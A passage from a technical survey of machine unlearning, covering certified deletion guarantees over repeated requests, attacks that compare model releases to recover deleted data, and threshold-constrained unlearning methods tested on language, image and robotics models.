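| MNIST, ten digits | 1.00 | 1.8 |
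| EPSILON | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR, cats and ships | 0.94 | 6.9 |
| COVTYPE, forest types | 0.88 | 20.7 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.48 | 49.4 |

The paper describes the errors as low except on COVTYPE and HIGGS, and the estimate as mildly conservative. But if the limit is 4%, an estimate that is off by 6 or 7 points is too inaccurate to be useful.

This test also favours the estimate because every deletion came from a single class, which unbalances the training data and lowers accuracy on the test data and the deleted data together. When Mahadevan and Mathioudakis spread the deletions evenly over the classes, even a retrained model kept its test accuracy until more than 90% of the data was gone. Ordinary privacy requests are probably closer to this second case, so test accuracy would hardly change and the trigger would not fire, however much the model still retained about the people who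 had asked for deletion.

As a stronger check, the method lets an auditor spot-check the budget at any time by retraining the model and comparing the disparity with the limit. This is practical for linear models.

### Requests that depend on earlier releases

Requests like Alice's, which depend on what an earlier release revealed, are called adaptive. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues point out that most earlier guarantees for a series of deletions do not cover adaptive requests for models with non-convex losses, such as neural networks. They extend the guarantee that an unlearned model is close to a retrained one so that it also covers these requests.

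*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) argues that closeness to retraining is the wrong standard once requests are adaptive. In its example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a database, which contains −2, 2 and a secret number that is either −1 or 1. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number requests deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

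- If the secret is −1, the sum is −1. The owners of −2 and −1 leave, and the new sum is 2.
- If the secret is 1, the sum is 1. The owners of 1 and 2 leave, and the new sum is −2.

The secret number is gone in both cases, and the new model is exactly what retraining would produce. But anyone who knows how people react can work out the secret from the new sum without having seen the old model or the requests. Something similar could happen if a model revealed that a person was in the training data and many members of that person's group then asked for deletion. The group's absence from the next model would suggest that the deleted person's data had been in the original training set.

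Chourasia and Shah's second objection concerns hidden states and applies even when requests are not adaptive. They prove that an algorithm can satisfy a certificate at every release and still reveal a deleted record over many releases. Suppose the hidden state still stores one yes-or-no fact about Alice, and each release includes a random bit that matches the fact 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a retrained model. Each release satisfies the certificate with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, but after 21 releases the majority of the bits has about a 97% chance of matching the fact. Descent-to-Delete's hidden state doesn't have to leak like this, but a certificate for each release cannot rule it out.

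Chourasia and Shah therefore ban hidden states and use a new reference, requiring the unlearned model to be close to the output of some process that never saw the deleted record or any request influenced by it. To achieve this under adaptive requests, they also require differential privacy for the people who remain, meaning that replacing any one person's record barely changes the distribution of released models. A release then reveals little about anyone, so later requests cannot carry much information about a deleted person.

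If the guarantee for non-adaptive requests is ε₁ and the privacy guarantee for the remaining records is ε₂, both measured in Rényi divergence, the guarantee for requesters who have seen p earlier releases is

ε₁ + p·ε₂.

This budget also runs out, but when it does now depends on how many releases people have seen. With ε₁ = 0.02, ε₂ = 0.05 and a limit of 1, it lasts for 19 visible releases, or about a year and a half of monthly updates. A smaller ε₂ extends the budget but requires more noise. Their own algorithm adds noise at every gradient step, and for convex losses the number of steps per request does not grow over time.

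The objection about adaptive requests matters most for personal data. When a developer removes hazardous knowledge, the subject of the forget set is usually known, and the concern is what the model can still do. Even for personal data, Chourasia and Shah's guarantee applies only if the attacker sees just the releases made after the deletion. Anyone who kept a copy of an earlier release can still query it or compare it with the new one.

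## Certificates that hold over a long series of deletions

Guo and colleagues' method requires retraining when its error budget runs out. Descent-to-Delete avoids this, but only by running many gradient steps for every request. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) propose Counterfactual Sequential Unlearning (CoSU), which changes what the certificate compares the model with. A developer can then run the same few steps for each request, and the noise does not grow with the number of earlier requests.

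### Two references for one release

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol ask for deletion, in that order, and the developer wants to certify the release that follows Carol's request. The cumulative reference is the usual one, a model retrained without any of their data. The counterfactual reference repeats the actual history with only Carol's data missing. The developer trains on Alice's and Bob's data, deletes it with the same method as before, and replaces Carol's request with an empty request of the same size.

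Benarroch and colleagues argue that the cumulative reference is unfair to later requesters. Suppose the original training was differentially private, with enough noise to hide any one person. The first person to leave has a good guarantee without further work. By the hundredth request, the reference excludes a hundred people, so the same noise gives a much weaker guarantee, although the hundredth person is no more exposed than the first was.

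Carol's certificate remains valid in later rounds because, from her deletion onwards, the actual run and her reference run apply the same updates to the same data. Applying the same update to both runs cannot make them easier to tell apart. After three requests, the model has three certificates, one for each person.

These certificates do not combine into one against the cumulative reference. Carol's reference model was also trained on Alice's data, so Carol's certificate does not limit what remains of Alice's data. Separate certificates are reasonable for three strangers, but they are much less useful to a developer who removes one hazardous subject in twenty batches, because each certificate would compare the model with one trained on the other nineteen batches.

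### Why the noise stays bounded

CoSU uses ordinary gradient descent with added noise. For each request, the developer drops the group's records from the data and runs K gradient steps on what remains, with fresh noise at every step. The developer then releases the resulting weights and keeps only those weights and the remaining data, so there is no hidden state.

Under the same condition on the loss as in Descent-to-Delete, a gradient step multiplies the distance between two runs by at most some c below 1. Now compare the actual run with the run that never included Carol. While her g records are in the data, each step can push the two runs apart by at most ηMg, where η is the step size and M limits the gradient from any one record. Each step also shrinks the existing gap, which therefore never exceeds

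ηMg(1 + c + c² + …) = ηMg/(1 − c).

After her request, both runs use the same data, and K steps reduce the gap to at most

c^K · ηMg/(1 − c).

This limit does not depend on the number of earlier requests. In the experiment described below, c is about 0.98 and an average person contributed 113 records. With these values, the gap is at most 0.052 after five steps, or 0.021 after 51. The noise only has to hide this gap, so the upper limit on the noise depends on the size of the current request, the strictness of its certificate and K.

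Some noise from earlier releases also remains in the weights, and CoSU counts it towards the amount needed. This matters most when K is small. With five steps per request, average accuracy in the experiment was 81.0%, but it would have been 62.1% if the old noise had not been counted in any round.

Utility stops falling for a similar reason. The excess risk is the amount by which the model's loss on the remaining data exceeds the lowest possible loss. If no group has more than g records, the expected excess risk after round r is at most

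c^{Kr}E₀ + [Bc^{2K}/(1 − c^K)] · [g²/(1 − c^K) + ph²].

E₀ bounds the excess risk after the original training, B is a constant that depends on the loss, and p is the number of weights. h is an upper limit on group size relative to the privacy level, so it is larger for stricter certificates. The first term approaches zero as the number of rounds r grows, and the other terms do not depend on r, so the bound reaches a plateau. In the second bracket, g² comes from the shift of the optimum when a group leaves, and ph² comes from the noise. In a test with groups of varying size, the bound was typically about 80 times the measured excess risk, so it proves that a plateau exists but is a poor estimate of its height.

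### One hundred writers leave

The experiment used the digits in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. The training data had 279,306 images by 2,480 writers. A fixed network, trained earlier on other pictures, turned each image into 128 numbers, and a logistic regression with 1,280 weights learned to recognise the digit from them. The experiment then deleted 100 randomly chosen writers one at a time, removing all of each writer's images and certifying each deletion at ε = 0.5. Accuracy was 88.4% before the first deletion.

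| Method | Steps per request | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSU | 5 | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| CoSU | 15 | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| CoSU | 31 | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| CoSU | 51 | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| Private training, all images | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Private training, at most 34 images per writer | 0 | 79.6% | 79.6% |

Full retraining takes 200 steps and reached 88.3% accuracy after the last request. CoSU with 51 steps therefore needs about a quarter of the computation and loses about one point of accuracy. Differentially private training needs no work when a request arrives, but it lowers accuracy from the first release because the developer must plan for the largest possible request. Its disadvantage depends on how strict the certificate is. At ε = 1, the better private model reached 87.5%, against 88.1% for CoSU with 51 steps.

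CoSU's noise grows with the size of each request, so deleting a large group can temporarily make the model much less accurate. Benarroch and colleagues also tested departures by organisations of up to three writers, with up to 390 images in total. After the largest departures, accuracy fell to about 75% with 51 steps and about 50% with 15. It recovered in later rounds, but anyone using the model in the meantime would have had the less accurate release. A developer would still need to set a minimum utility for each release.

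Another test compared certified methods on 50 single-image deletions. CoSU, Descent-to-Delete and Langevin Unlearning, an earlier noisy gradient method, all kept 88.5% accuracy on the requests they processed. CoSU used five steps per request, while Descent-to-Delete used 339 to 344, more than half of the 610 steps that retraining took. Langevin Unlearning needed 474 more steps for each request than for the one before, and from the third request on it needed more steps than a full retraining.

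This compares only computation, because the other two methods certify against the cumulative reference, which covers all deletions at once. Descent-to-Delete also kept slightly more accuracy when requests removed all of a writer's data. Over twelve such requests, it stayed at 88.5% accuracy with about 340 steps, while CoSU reached 87.2% with 51.

### Requests that belong together

The counterfactual reference leaves everyone else's deletion requests unchanged. This makes sense only if the others would have made the same requests had the deleted person never been in the data. That assumption fails when colleagues leave together, or when one person sends several requests. If Bob asks for deletion only because Alice's data was in the model, he would make no request in a world without her data. Anyone who can see the list of requests can then tell the two worlds apart, and adding noise to the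 weights cannot hide the difference.

Benarroch and colleagues measured the harm with an attack that tries to decide whether a person was in the training data and later deleted, or was never there. The attacker knows all the other records and sees the final weights. They deliberately chose a bad case, in which the deleted person had 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image, so that all of that person's records pulled the model in the same direction. Each deletion used five steps and a certificate at ε = 1. If the attacker's scores follow a bell curve in each case, the certificate allows the two averages to differ by at most 0.30 standard deviations. They ran the process 1,024 times with the person and 1,024 times without.

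| Number of requests | Certified difference per request | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Each of the eight small requests had a valid certificate by its own calculation, but the person's total exposure was three times the certified level. The noise added for each request was enough to hide two images. Five gradient steps remove only about 9% of the gap left by earlier requests, so by the eighth request the remaining gaps add up to about 5.8 times what the noise was meant to hide. The measured rise from 0.15 to 0.91 is close to that factor.

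An ordinary writer with 101 images was much safer. The measured difference never exceeded 0.14, even with eight requests, because that writer's images changed the model far less than the worst case allows. But a certificate has to hold in the worst case, and a developer cannot tell in advance who will be exposed.

If the developer knows that requests belong together, the simplest remedy is to process them as one group. When they arrive at different times, CoSU can certify them jointly against a run that lacks the whole group, but this takes more noise. In a long series where all requests belong together, the noise approaches 1/(1 − c^K) times the usual amount, about 1.6 times with 51 steps per request and 10.6 times with five. Recognising the groups may be harder than tolerating the extra noise. For example, a news story about a model could prompt hundreds of strangers to ask for deletion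 in the same week. CoSU also excludes adaptive requests.

### What two releases reveal together

CoSU assumes that the developer withdraws each release when the next one appears, so that nobody can still query or inspect the old model. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, explain the danger of leaving the old model available with a model that is the sum of everyone's numbers. Someone who sees the sum before and after Alice leaves can subtract to get her number, even though the new sum is exactly what retraining would produce.

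Certifying each release separately does not prevent this kind of attack. In a simplified version of another of their examples, the original release is a coin flip that ignores the data. When Alice leaves, the developer publishes the same result if her secret answer is no and the opposite result if it is yes. Each release alone is a fair coin flip that contains no information about Alice, but comparing the two reveals her answer. Chourasia and Shah ban hidden states, but their guarantee does not prevent this attack either, because it considers one release at a time and the attack needs no stored state beyond the previous release.

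Comparing releases can also expose people who never requested a deletion. Suppose five people have the numbers 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and the model is their median, 4. If the 9 is deleted and the model takes the lower of the two middle values, the next release is 3, which belongs to someone who stayed. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some specially built tasks, an attacker who controls a small number of records can recover almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one by one. This can happen even if the original release was differentially private and the developer retrains perfectly after each deletion.

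One remedy for sums protects the people who remain. The developer publishes one noisy sum and then subtracts each deleted number exactly, which requires no further noise however many people leave. However, anyone who compares two releases still learns the numbers of those who left.

Companies commonly keep earlier versions of a model for rollback, auditing, debugging or gradual deployment, according to *TRACE* (2026). Developers who publish a model's weights cannot withdraw them. *TRACE* presents an attack on unlearned language models that looks for tokens whose internal representations differ between the old and new models and assembles them into candidate sentences.

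Attackers can learn far more about deleted data from the models before and after unlearning than from one model alone. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of attacks that reconstruct deleted chest X-rays. The mean squared error was 0.208 for a basic attack and 0.064 for an attack that used the difference between the original and unlearned models.

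*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that if the models before and after a deletion differ enough to prove the deletion to an outsider, they also differ enough to reveal that the deleted text was in the training data. An auditor may need access to both versions, while ordinary users should have only the latest.

### Certifying the whole series

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates that cover all releases together. A pointwise certificate requires each release to be hard to distinguish from a retrained model with the same noise. A pathwise certificate requires the full list of releases to be hard to distinguish from a list of such retrained models, one for each round. Both use the cumulative reference.

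The coin example could satisfy a pointwise certificate but would fail a pathwise one, because retraining would flip a fresh coin each time, whereas the second published result depends on the first and on Alice's answer. The exact sum satisfies both, because retraining would publish the same two sums. A pathwise certificate therefore limits only the leakage that the unlearning method adds to what a series of retrained models would leak anyway, so a developer may still have good reason to withdraw old releases.

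The method takes Newton steps, as Guo and colleagues' does, but uses an approximate solver that never inverts the matrix of second derivatives. Shang and colleagues prove how many steps are enough for each deletion, with high probability and for large enough datasets.

| | Pointwise certificate | Pathwise certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state allowed | 1 step | 2 steps |
| No hidden state | 2 steps | 3 steps |

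Without a hidden state, each round must start from the noisy published weights, which are further from the new optimum. A pathwise certificate needs more noise for the same error, because an attacker can use all T releases. The noise grows with the square root of T, so the developer reduces the remaining error to keep the model useful. Close to the optimum, each Newton step roughly squares the error, so one more step is enough in either case.

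In one experiment with 1,200 examples, 300 deletions and ε = 1, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.009 per weight for a pointwise certificate and 0.15 for a pathwise one, about 17 times as much. *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems* (2025) covers a series by splitting ε equally among a maximum number of deletions. With 300 deletions, each would get 1/300 of the total and need roughly 300 times the noise. Both approaches require the developer to choose the number of deletions in advance, so a pathwise certificate still covers only that many.

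The step counts cannot be lower in general. For each of the three cases that need more than one step, Shang and colleagues construct models in which at least one deletion in the series almost certainly needs the full number of steps. The result applies only to their update rule and noise settings, and does not rule out a better method.

### A check before every release

The theory could be wrong for a particular dataset, or an unlucky draw of noise could leave the model too far from the optimum. The algorithm therefore checks the gradient after every Newton step. If the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction, then

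distance to the retrained weights ≤ length of the gradient / m.

The developer can compute the gradient from the remaining data without knowing the retrained weights. If the allowed distance is τ, the model passes when the gradient's length is at most mτ. With m = 0.1 and τ = 1/1,200, as in the experiments, that limit is about 0.00008. If the model still fails after its allotted steps, the developer runs ordinary gradient descent until it passes, and only then adds noise and releases it.

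In ten runs of 300 deletions each, 14 of the 3,000 deletions needed this fallback. The data was deliberately difficult, varying much more in one direction than in the others. Gradient descent alone needed at least 125 times as many arithmetic operations to obtain a pathwise certificate as the method did with its fallback included.

Another experiment shows how much error each round has to remove. By the 300th deletion under pathwise certification, the weights started the round at an average of about 3,347 times the allowed distance from the retrained weights. The first Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the final weights were at 0.028 times the allowed distance before the new noise was added.

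Unlike Guo and colleagues' running budget, this check measures the remaining error again each round, so nothing accumulates in the certified distance. It also has a threshold derived from a proof, which Shi and colleagues' two monitors lack.

The certificate covers only the released weights, not the number of steps, the running time or whether the fallback ran, all of which could depend on the deleted record. A developer who publishes a log of these checks to reassure the public would need a separate argument that the log does not leak information about deleted records.

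### Models that are not convex

Like Guo and colleagues' method, CoSU and the gradient check cover only convex models, such as logistic regression or the last layer of a fixed network. Both need a known minimum curvature, and Shang and colleagues also assume normally distributed inputs and a deletion order fixed in advance. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the original and retrained models to be arbitrarily far apart, but its example that satisfies all the assumptions is still a linear model with a convex penalty.

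Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, prove a result for non-convex models that learn a series of tasks, each with its own dataset. For a new task, the developer minimises the loss on its data plus a penalty, (λ/2)|w − w′|², where w′ are the weights before the task. Deletion requests then target earlier tasks. Let μ be the lowest curvature of the loss in the region the weights pass through, which is negative when the loss is non-convex. If λ is greater than −μ, the penalty makes each task's training problem convex within that region.

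Their simplest method leaves the weights as they are and adds enough noise to hide the deleted tasks. If k retained tasks have followed a deleted task, its remaining effect on the weights is at most

(L/λ)ρ^k, where ρ = λ/(λ + μ)

and L limits how fast the loss can change. The total error bound is the sum over all deleted tasks. When μ is positive, ρ is below 1 and old tasks fade by themselves. But for a classifier on CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues estimated μ at −0.8, which puts ρ above 1. With λ = 10, ρ would be about 1.09, and the bound for one deleted task would more than double over the next ten tasks. With λ = 200, it would grow by only about 4%. A large λ keeps the bound under control but makes the model worse at learning new tasks.

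A more accurate method stores information about the curvature of each task and uses it to subtract the deleted task's effect. Hu and colleagues tested both methods on 30 tasks. With curvature information, the proved limit on the distance from the retrained weights was about 0.022, and the measured distance was about 0.004. Without it, the figures were 0.090 and 0.047. When some later requests named tasks from before the previous deletion, the final error was about twice as large as when the same tasks were deleted in an orderly sequence, which people who ask for erasure will not follow.

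These bounds hold for a non-convex model, but the certificate they give is weak. Hu and colleagues used ε = 8, well above the ε of about 4.6 at which the bound in the previous section's ceiling example became uninformative.

They also estimated L and the curvature from 100 random points near the starting weights, but the largest value in a sample may be below the true maximum. For L, they compared the loss at pairs of points. In a space of 419,684 dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to be close to the steepest one, so the estimate of L is probably too low. If it is, the noise may not be enough for the stated certificate.

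The noise also becomes a larger problem as models grow, because for a fixed error bound its total length increases with the square root of the number of weights. At ε = 8 and a δ of one in a million, the noise is about 430 times the error bound for this classifier, and it would be about 21,000 times the bound for a model with a billion weights.

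## Forgetting thresholds written into training as constraints

Certificates for large non-convex models are still weak, so the developer of a language model needs another way to set an explicit limit. One option is to train the model under a constraint that caps its residual competence. This does not prove that the model resembles the retrained reference, but it works on models with billions of weights.

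### Why a weighted sum sets no ceiling

Many unlearning methods minimise a single sum,

retain loss − w × forget loss,

where the developer chooses the weight w. The weight determines how much utility the training program will give up for more forgetting, but it doesn't determine how much forgetting results.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number θ, which starts at 0. Its forget loss is θ and its retain loss is θ²/2. If training minimizes the retain loss minus w times the forget loss, or θ²/2 − wθ, the minimum is at θ = w, so a developer who wants a forget loss of 0.5 will find by trial that w = 0.5 works. If the retain loss were 2θ² instead, the same weight would give a forget loss of only 0.125. In repeated unlearning, the model and the forget set both change every round, so a weight tuned in round 1 may be quite wrong by round 10.

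The constrained version is to minimise θ²/2 while keeping θ at 0.5 or more. A multiplier λ replaces the fixed weight, and the training program adjusts it. For a given λ, the program minimises θ²/2 + λ(0.5 − θ), which gives θ = λ. It then updates the multiplier according to the shortfall, with a step size of 0.5:

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.5 × (0.5 − θ)).

| Update | θ | Shortfall | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
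| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

Both θ and the multiplier λ approach 0.5. With a retain loss of 2θ², λ would rise to 2, but θ would still end at 0.5. The final λ is also the rate at which the retain loss rises with the required forget loss, so at λ = 0.5, raising the required forget loss by 0.01 would raise the retain loss by about 0.005.

In this example, θ approaches the threshold from below, so a run that stops early violates the constraint, and a developer has to check the final model. For neural networks, the multiplier may not lead to the best solution. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, note that the usual guarantee requires convex losses and a convex set of possible models. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, prove a similar guarantee for image generators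 with a separate threshold for each unwanted concept, even though some of their constraints are not convex. Their proof covers all probability distributions over images, which a real network can only approximate.

### Which side gets the limit

Entesari and colleagues constrain the retain loss, which may rise to at most (1 + α) times its original value. Within that limit, training minimizes a forget loss that pushes the model towards giving every possible next word the same probability. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a minimum. The constraint limits the damage to the model's other abilities, but it doesn't limit how much of the targeted ability remains.

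The original value of the retain loss should come from the first model, not the previous release. Otherwise an α of 0.05 would let the loss grow by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, in 20 rounds.

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, reverse the roles. The forget loss must be at least α (here a threshold, not a percentage), and the training program minimises the retain loss. The multiplier follows the same rule as in the example:

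new λ = max(0, λ + μ(α − forget loss)),

where μ is the step size. When λ reaches zero, SAUL skips the forget update and trains only on the retain set. In the one-number example λ could not stay at zero, because the retain loss would immediately pull θ back below 0.5. In a large model, training on retained data may leave the forgotten answers alone, and then the forgetting can stop. SAUL also measures the forget loss after a small weight change chosen to bring the deleted material back, so the threshold has some margin against later changes of that size.

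Choi and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on TOFU, with 1% of the data to forget. The fairest comparison is between Entesari and colleagues' method, which uses the retain limit, and a version of SAUL without the weight changes. Their utility was almost the same, at 66.2 and 66.0 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model. But overlap with the deleted answers was 0.17 for Entesari and colleagues' method and 0.01 for this version of SAUL. The full version of SAUL reached a utility of 72.8 with an overlap of 0.02.

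Sometimes no update can meet the forgetting requirement without harming utility. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, derive a test for when this happens from the forget and retain gradients. Their method, HAMU, lets each step move the weights by at most R and requires the forget loss to rise by at least Q. The largest possible rise is R times the length of the forget gradient. If Q is 60% of that maximum, the retain loss must rise whenever the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. This happens when the forget and retain data are very similar. The guaranteed rise in forget loss and the test both rely on a linear approximation and apply to one step at a time, so HAMU controls the pace of forgetting but doesn't set a final level of forgetting.

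### Reversing changes that forgetting did not need

A forget threshold prevents excessive forgetting, but the update that reaches it can still damage unrelated abilities. In *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this damage a developer can undo without bringing back the deleted material. They call the reversible part recoverable drift. They copied models at several points during unlearning and trained the copies back towards the original model. This generally reduced the internal changes on retained material while forgetting stayed about the same, but the gain in utility varied between unlearning methods.

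Their own method, Propose-Then-Project Unlearning (PTP-U), has a separate threshold for each fact. The model's support for fact u is

S_u(θ) = average of [ℓ(a | q) − ℓ(a | q̄)],

where q is a question about the fact, a is the answer, and q̄ is a similar question that leaves out the relevant relation. The average covers several phrasings of the question and the answer. ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes. Subtracting the second term allows for what the model would guess anyway.

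The threshold is fixed throughout at b_u = S_u(θ₀) − log 2. Suppose the original model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.8 after q and 0.1 after q̄. The ratio is 8, and it has to fall to 4 or less. If the probability after q̄ stays at 0.1, the probability after q must fall to 0.4, which reduces the probability of a complete five-token answer from 33% to 1%. The model could also meet the threshold by raising the probability after q̄ to 0.2, which would leave the answer to q as likely as before.

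Chen and colleagues measure output drift as

D(θ) = average over s of KL(π₀(· | s) ‖ π_θ(· | s)),

where s is a piece of text unrelated to the forget set, and π₀ and π_θ are the next-token probabilities of the original and the current model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π₀/π_θ), weighted by the original probabilities. If the original model gives two words 50% each and the new one gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.22. PTP-U tries to minimise D(θ) while keeping S_u(θ) ≤ b_u for every fact.

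PTP-U does this in two stages. The first edits three neighbouring layers of the network until the model meets every threshold. A linear approximation of the constraints and a quadratic approximation of the drift give a formula for each edit. These approximations are accurate only for small changes, so PTP-U targets a reduction in support of at most 0.25 per edit, and the full reduction of log 2, or 0.69, takes about three edits. Within a layer, PTP-U changes the attention part first, then recalculates before changing the feed-forward part, because the first change alters its input. After each edit, it measures the actual scores. If they differ too much from the prediction, or the edit has broken a constraint that the model already met, PTP-U undoes the edit and tries a smaller one.

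The second stage trains the model on unrelated text to match a mixture of its current outputs and the original model's outputs. If the original model gives a word 90% and the current model gives it 50%, the first target is 70%. Multipliers increase the penalty for any fact that exceeds its threshold. PTP-U accepts a new version only if all thresholds still hold and the output drift has fallen. Otherwise it returns to the last accepted version and takes a smaller step.

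Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models. In the table, general knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The Harry Potter figure is how much the model's continuation of a passage overlaps with the original text.

| Model | Material to forget | Forget score before | After | General knowledge before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | WMDP biology | 72.7 | 28.1 | 68.4 | 63.8 |
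| Llama3.1-8B | WMDP cybersecurity | 47.4 | 29.8 | 68.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | WMDP biology | 75.5 | 30.1 | 79.4 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | WMDP cybersecurity | 61.1 | 31.2 | 79.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama2-7B | Harry Potter | 98.7 | 6.3 | 46.4 | 43.3 |

The Llama3.1 model would meet the 30% ceiling from the first section, and the Qwen model would narrowly miss it. Editing and recovery together took 35.5 minutes on the Llama3.1 model, of which recovery took only 3.7.

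Removing parts of the method shows what the thresholds contribute. These are averages over the two WMDP subjects for Llama3.1-8B:

| Version | WMDP | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| No second stage | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Second stage without thresholds | 44.6 | 64.8 |

The second stage regained about six points of general knowledge without undoing any of the forgetting, which is good evidence that some drift is recoverable. Without thresholds, it regained only one more point, and much of the hazardous knowledge returned. The original model scored 35 points above guessing on WMDP, compared with 4 after the full method and almost 20 after recovery without thresholds.

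### Choosing the threshold

These methods can enforce a threshold, but the developer still has to pick one. Choi and colleagues searched over values and settled on 10 for TOFU, 55 for the Harry Potter books and 0.0015 for WMDP. The values differ so much because each benchmark uses a different forget loss. The team chose the values that brought the test scores to the desired level, so the effective limit was on the test scores. They describe the choice of threshold as an open problem.

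Some of these values are also stricter than retraining. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books scored 28.9 on questions about their content, while SAUL scored 0.8. A relative ceiling for a copyright claim would not require a score that low. PTP-U's log 2 isn't based on retraining either. It halves the ratio for every fact, so a fact that the original model recalled very well can still be recalled better than one it barely recalled.

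Where retraining is feasible, it can supply the threshold. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, studied a robot arm that learned to move a cup from 130 human demonstrations. The deletion request covered the thirty that taught it to release the cup in the wrong place. They retrained the control model three times without those thirty and measured how much the retrained models' actions differed from one another in the same situations. They call this difference the floor, because an unlearned model that differs from a retrained model by this amount is as close to it as retrained models are to each other.

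The floor depended heavily on the phase of the movement. It was 1.81 where the wrong demonstrations depart from the correct ones, 7.27 at the end, and 3.77 overall. At the point of departure, the best edit reduced the difference between the edited and retrained models from about 4.0 to 3.5. This would have passed a test against the overall floor of 3.77, but it closed only a quarter of the gap to the correct floor of 1.81.

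Li and colleagues also tried to identify the deleted demonstrations from the model's loss on them. They scored this attack by how often it ranks a deleted demonstration above one that the model never saw, so 0.5 is chance. The score averaged 0.639 on retrained models, because the groups of demonstrations were small. Perfect retraining would therefore have failed a threshold of 0.5.

The behaviour and the attack needed separate thresholds. The best edit restored the robot's success to 18 of 20 trials, compared with 5 before the edit and 20 after retraining, yet the attack still scored 1.000. In one series, 300 steps of gradient ascent lowered the attack's score to 0.557 but raised the loss on the deleted demonstrations to 1.59 times the retrained model's. An unusually high loss is evidence that someone edited the model, so this loss needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

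Li and colleagues compared each edited version of this control model with 19 retrained models. Every edited version was more unusual than all 19, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest this test can produce.

### A target for each example

An unlearned model can match a retrained one on average but not on individual examples. In *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that SalUn's average accuracies on CIFAR-10 were close to those of a retrained model, with a combined score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. But for individual images, the scores from repeated unlearning barely overlapped with those from repeated retraining, with a non-overlap of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

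The SALA method gives each image its own target score. The developer trains shadow models on different random parts of the data, so that each image is used to train some of them but not others. The score for an image is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability a model assigns to the correct label. The model's scores for deleted images must match those of shadow models trained without them, and its scores for retained images must match those of shadow models trained on them.

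Suppose models that never saw a certain photograph have an average score of 2 on it (88% confidence), with a standard deviation of 0.5. A current score of 5 (99.3%) is six standard deviations too high. SALA accepts scores within two standard deviations of the average, here between 73% and 95% confidence. It also shifts each target slightly at random, since scores that all landed exactly on the average would look unnatural. Unlearning stops when at least 95% of the retained images, the deleted images and the hardest deleted images are within their ranges.

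Xiao and colleagues prove that the non-overlap is at most about 0.10 at these settings, but the measured value was 0.14. Part of the excess may be measurement error, because retraining scored 0.06. But the proof assumes each image has a 95% chance of being within its range, while the stopping rule only checks that 95% of the images are. The same 5% could fall outside their ranges every time, which would be 50 people in a request for 1,000 deletions.

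They also processed eight consecutive requests on CIFAR-10, each for 1,000 images, and reused the original targets for all of them. A version of SALA that needs less compute estimates the targets during the model's own training. It trains two copies on opposite halves of the data and later merges them, so the developer must plan for it before the first release.

| | Retraining | SALA, shadow models | SALA, cheaper targets |
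|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy, request 1 | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| Forget accuracy, request 8 | 93.8% | 94.7% | 96.4% |
| Non-overlap, request 1 | – | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Non-overlap, request 8 | – | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Total time for eight requests | 2.7 hours | 13.3 hours | 7.7 minutes |

Almost all the time for the shadow-model version went into preparation. At these speeds it would become cheaper than retraining after about 45 requests.

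Non-overlap did not get worse, but with the targets that took less compute, forget accuracy went from equal to retraining to 2.6 points above it. This could be a mild case of the forward failure that Shi and colleagues found. The targets may also have become outdated, since by the eighth request they still reflected the influence of 7,000 other images that had left the training data.

### Other prompts and later rounds

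A model can meet a constraint on average loss and still reproduce some of the facts it was meant to forget. If 20 questions have a forget loss of 19.5 and another 20 have a loss of 0.5, the average of 10 meets SAUL's TOFU threshold, although the model still gives the right tokens in the second group a probability of about 61%. PTP-U's separate thresholds prevent a high loss on one fact from offsetting a low loss on another, but each threshold still applies to an average over different phrasings.

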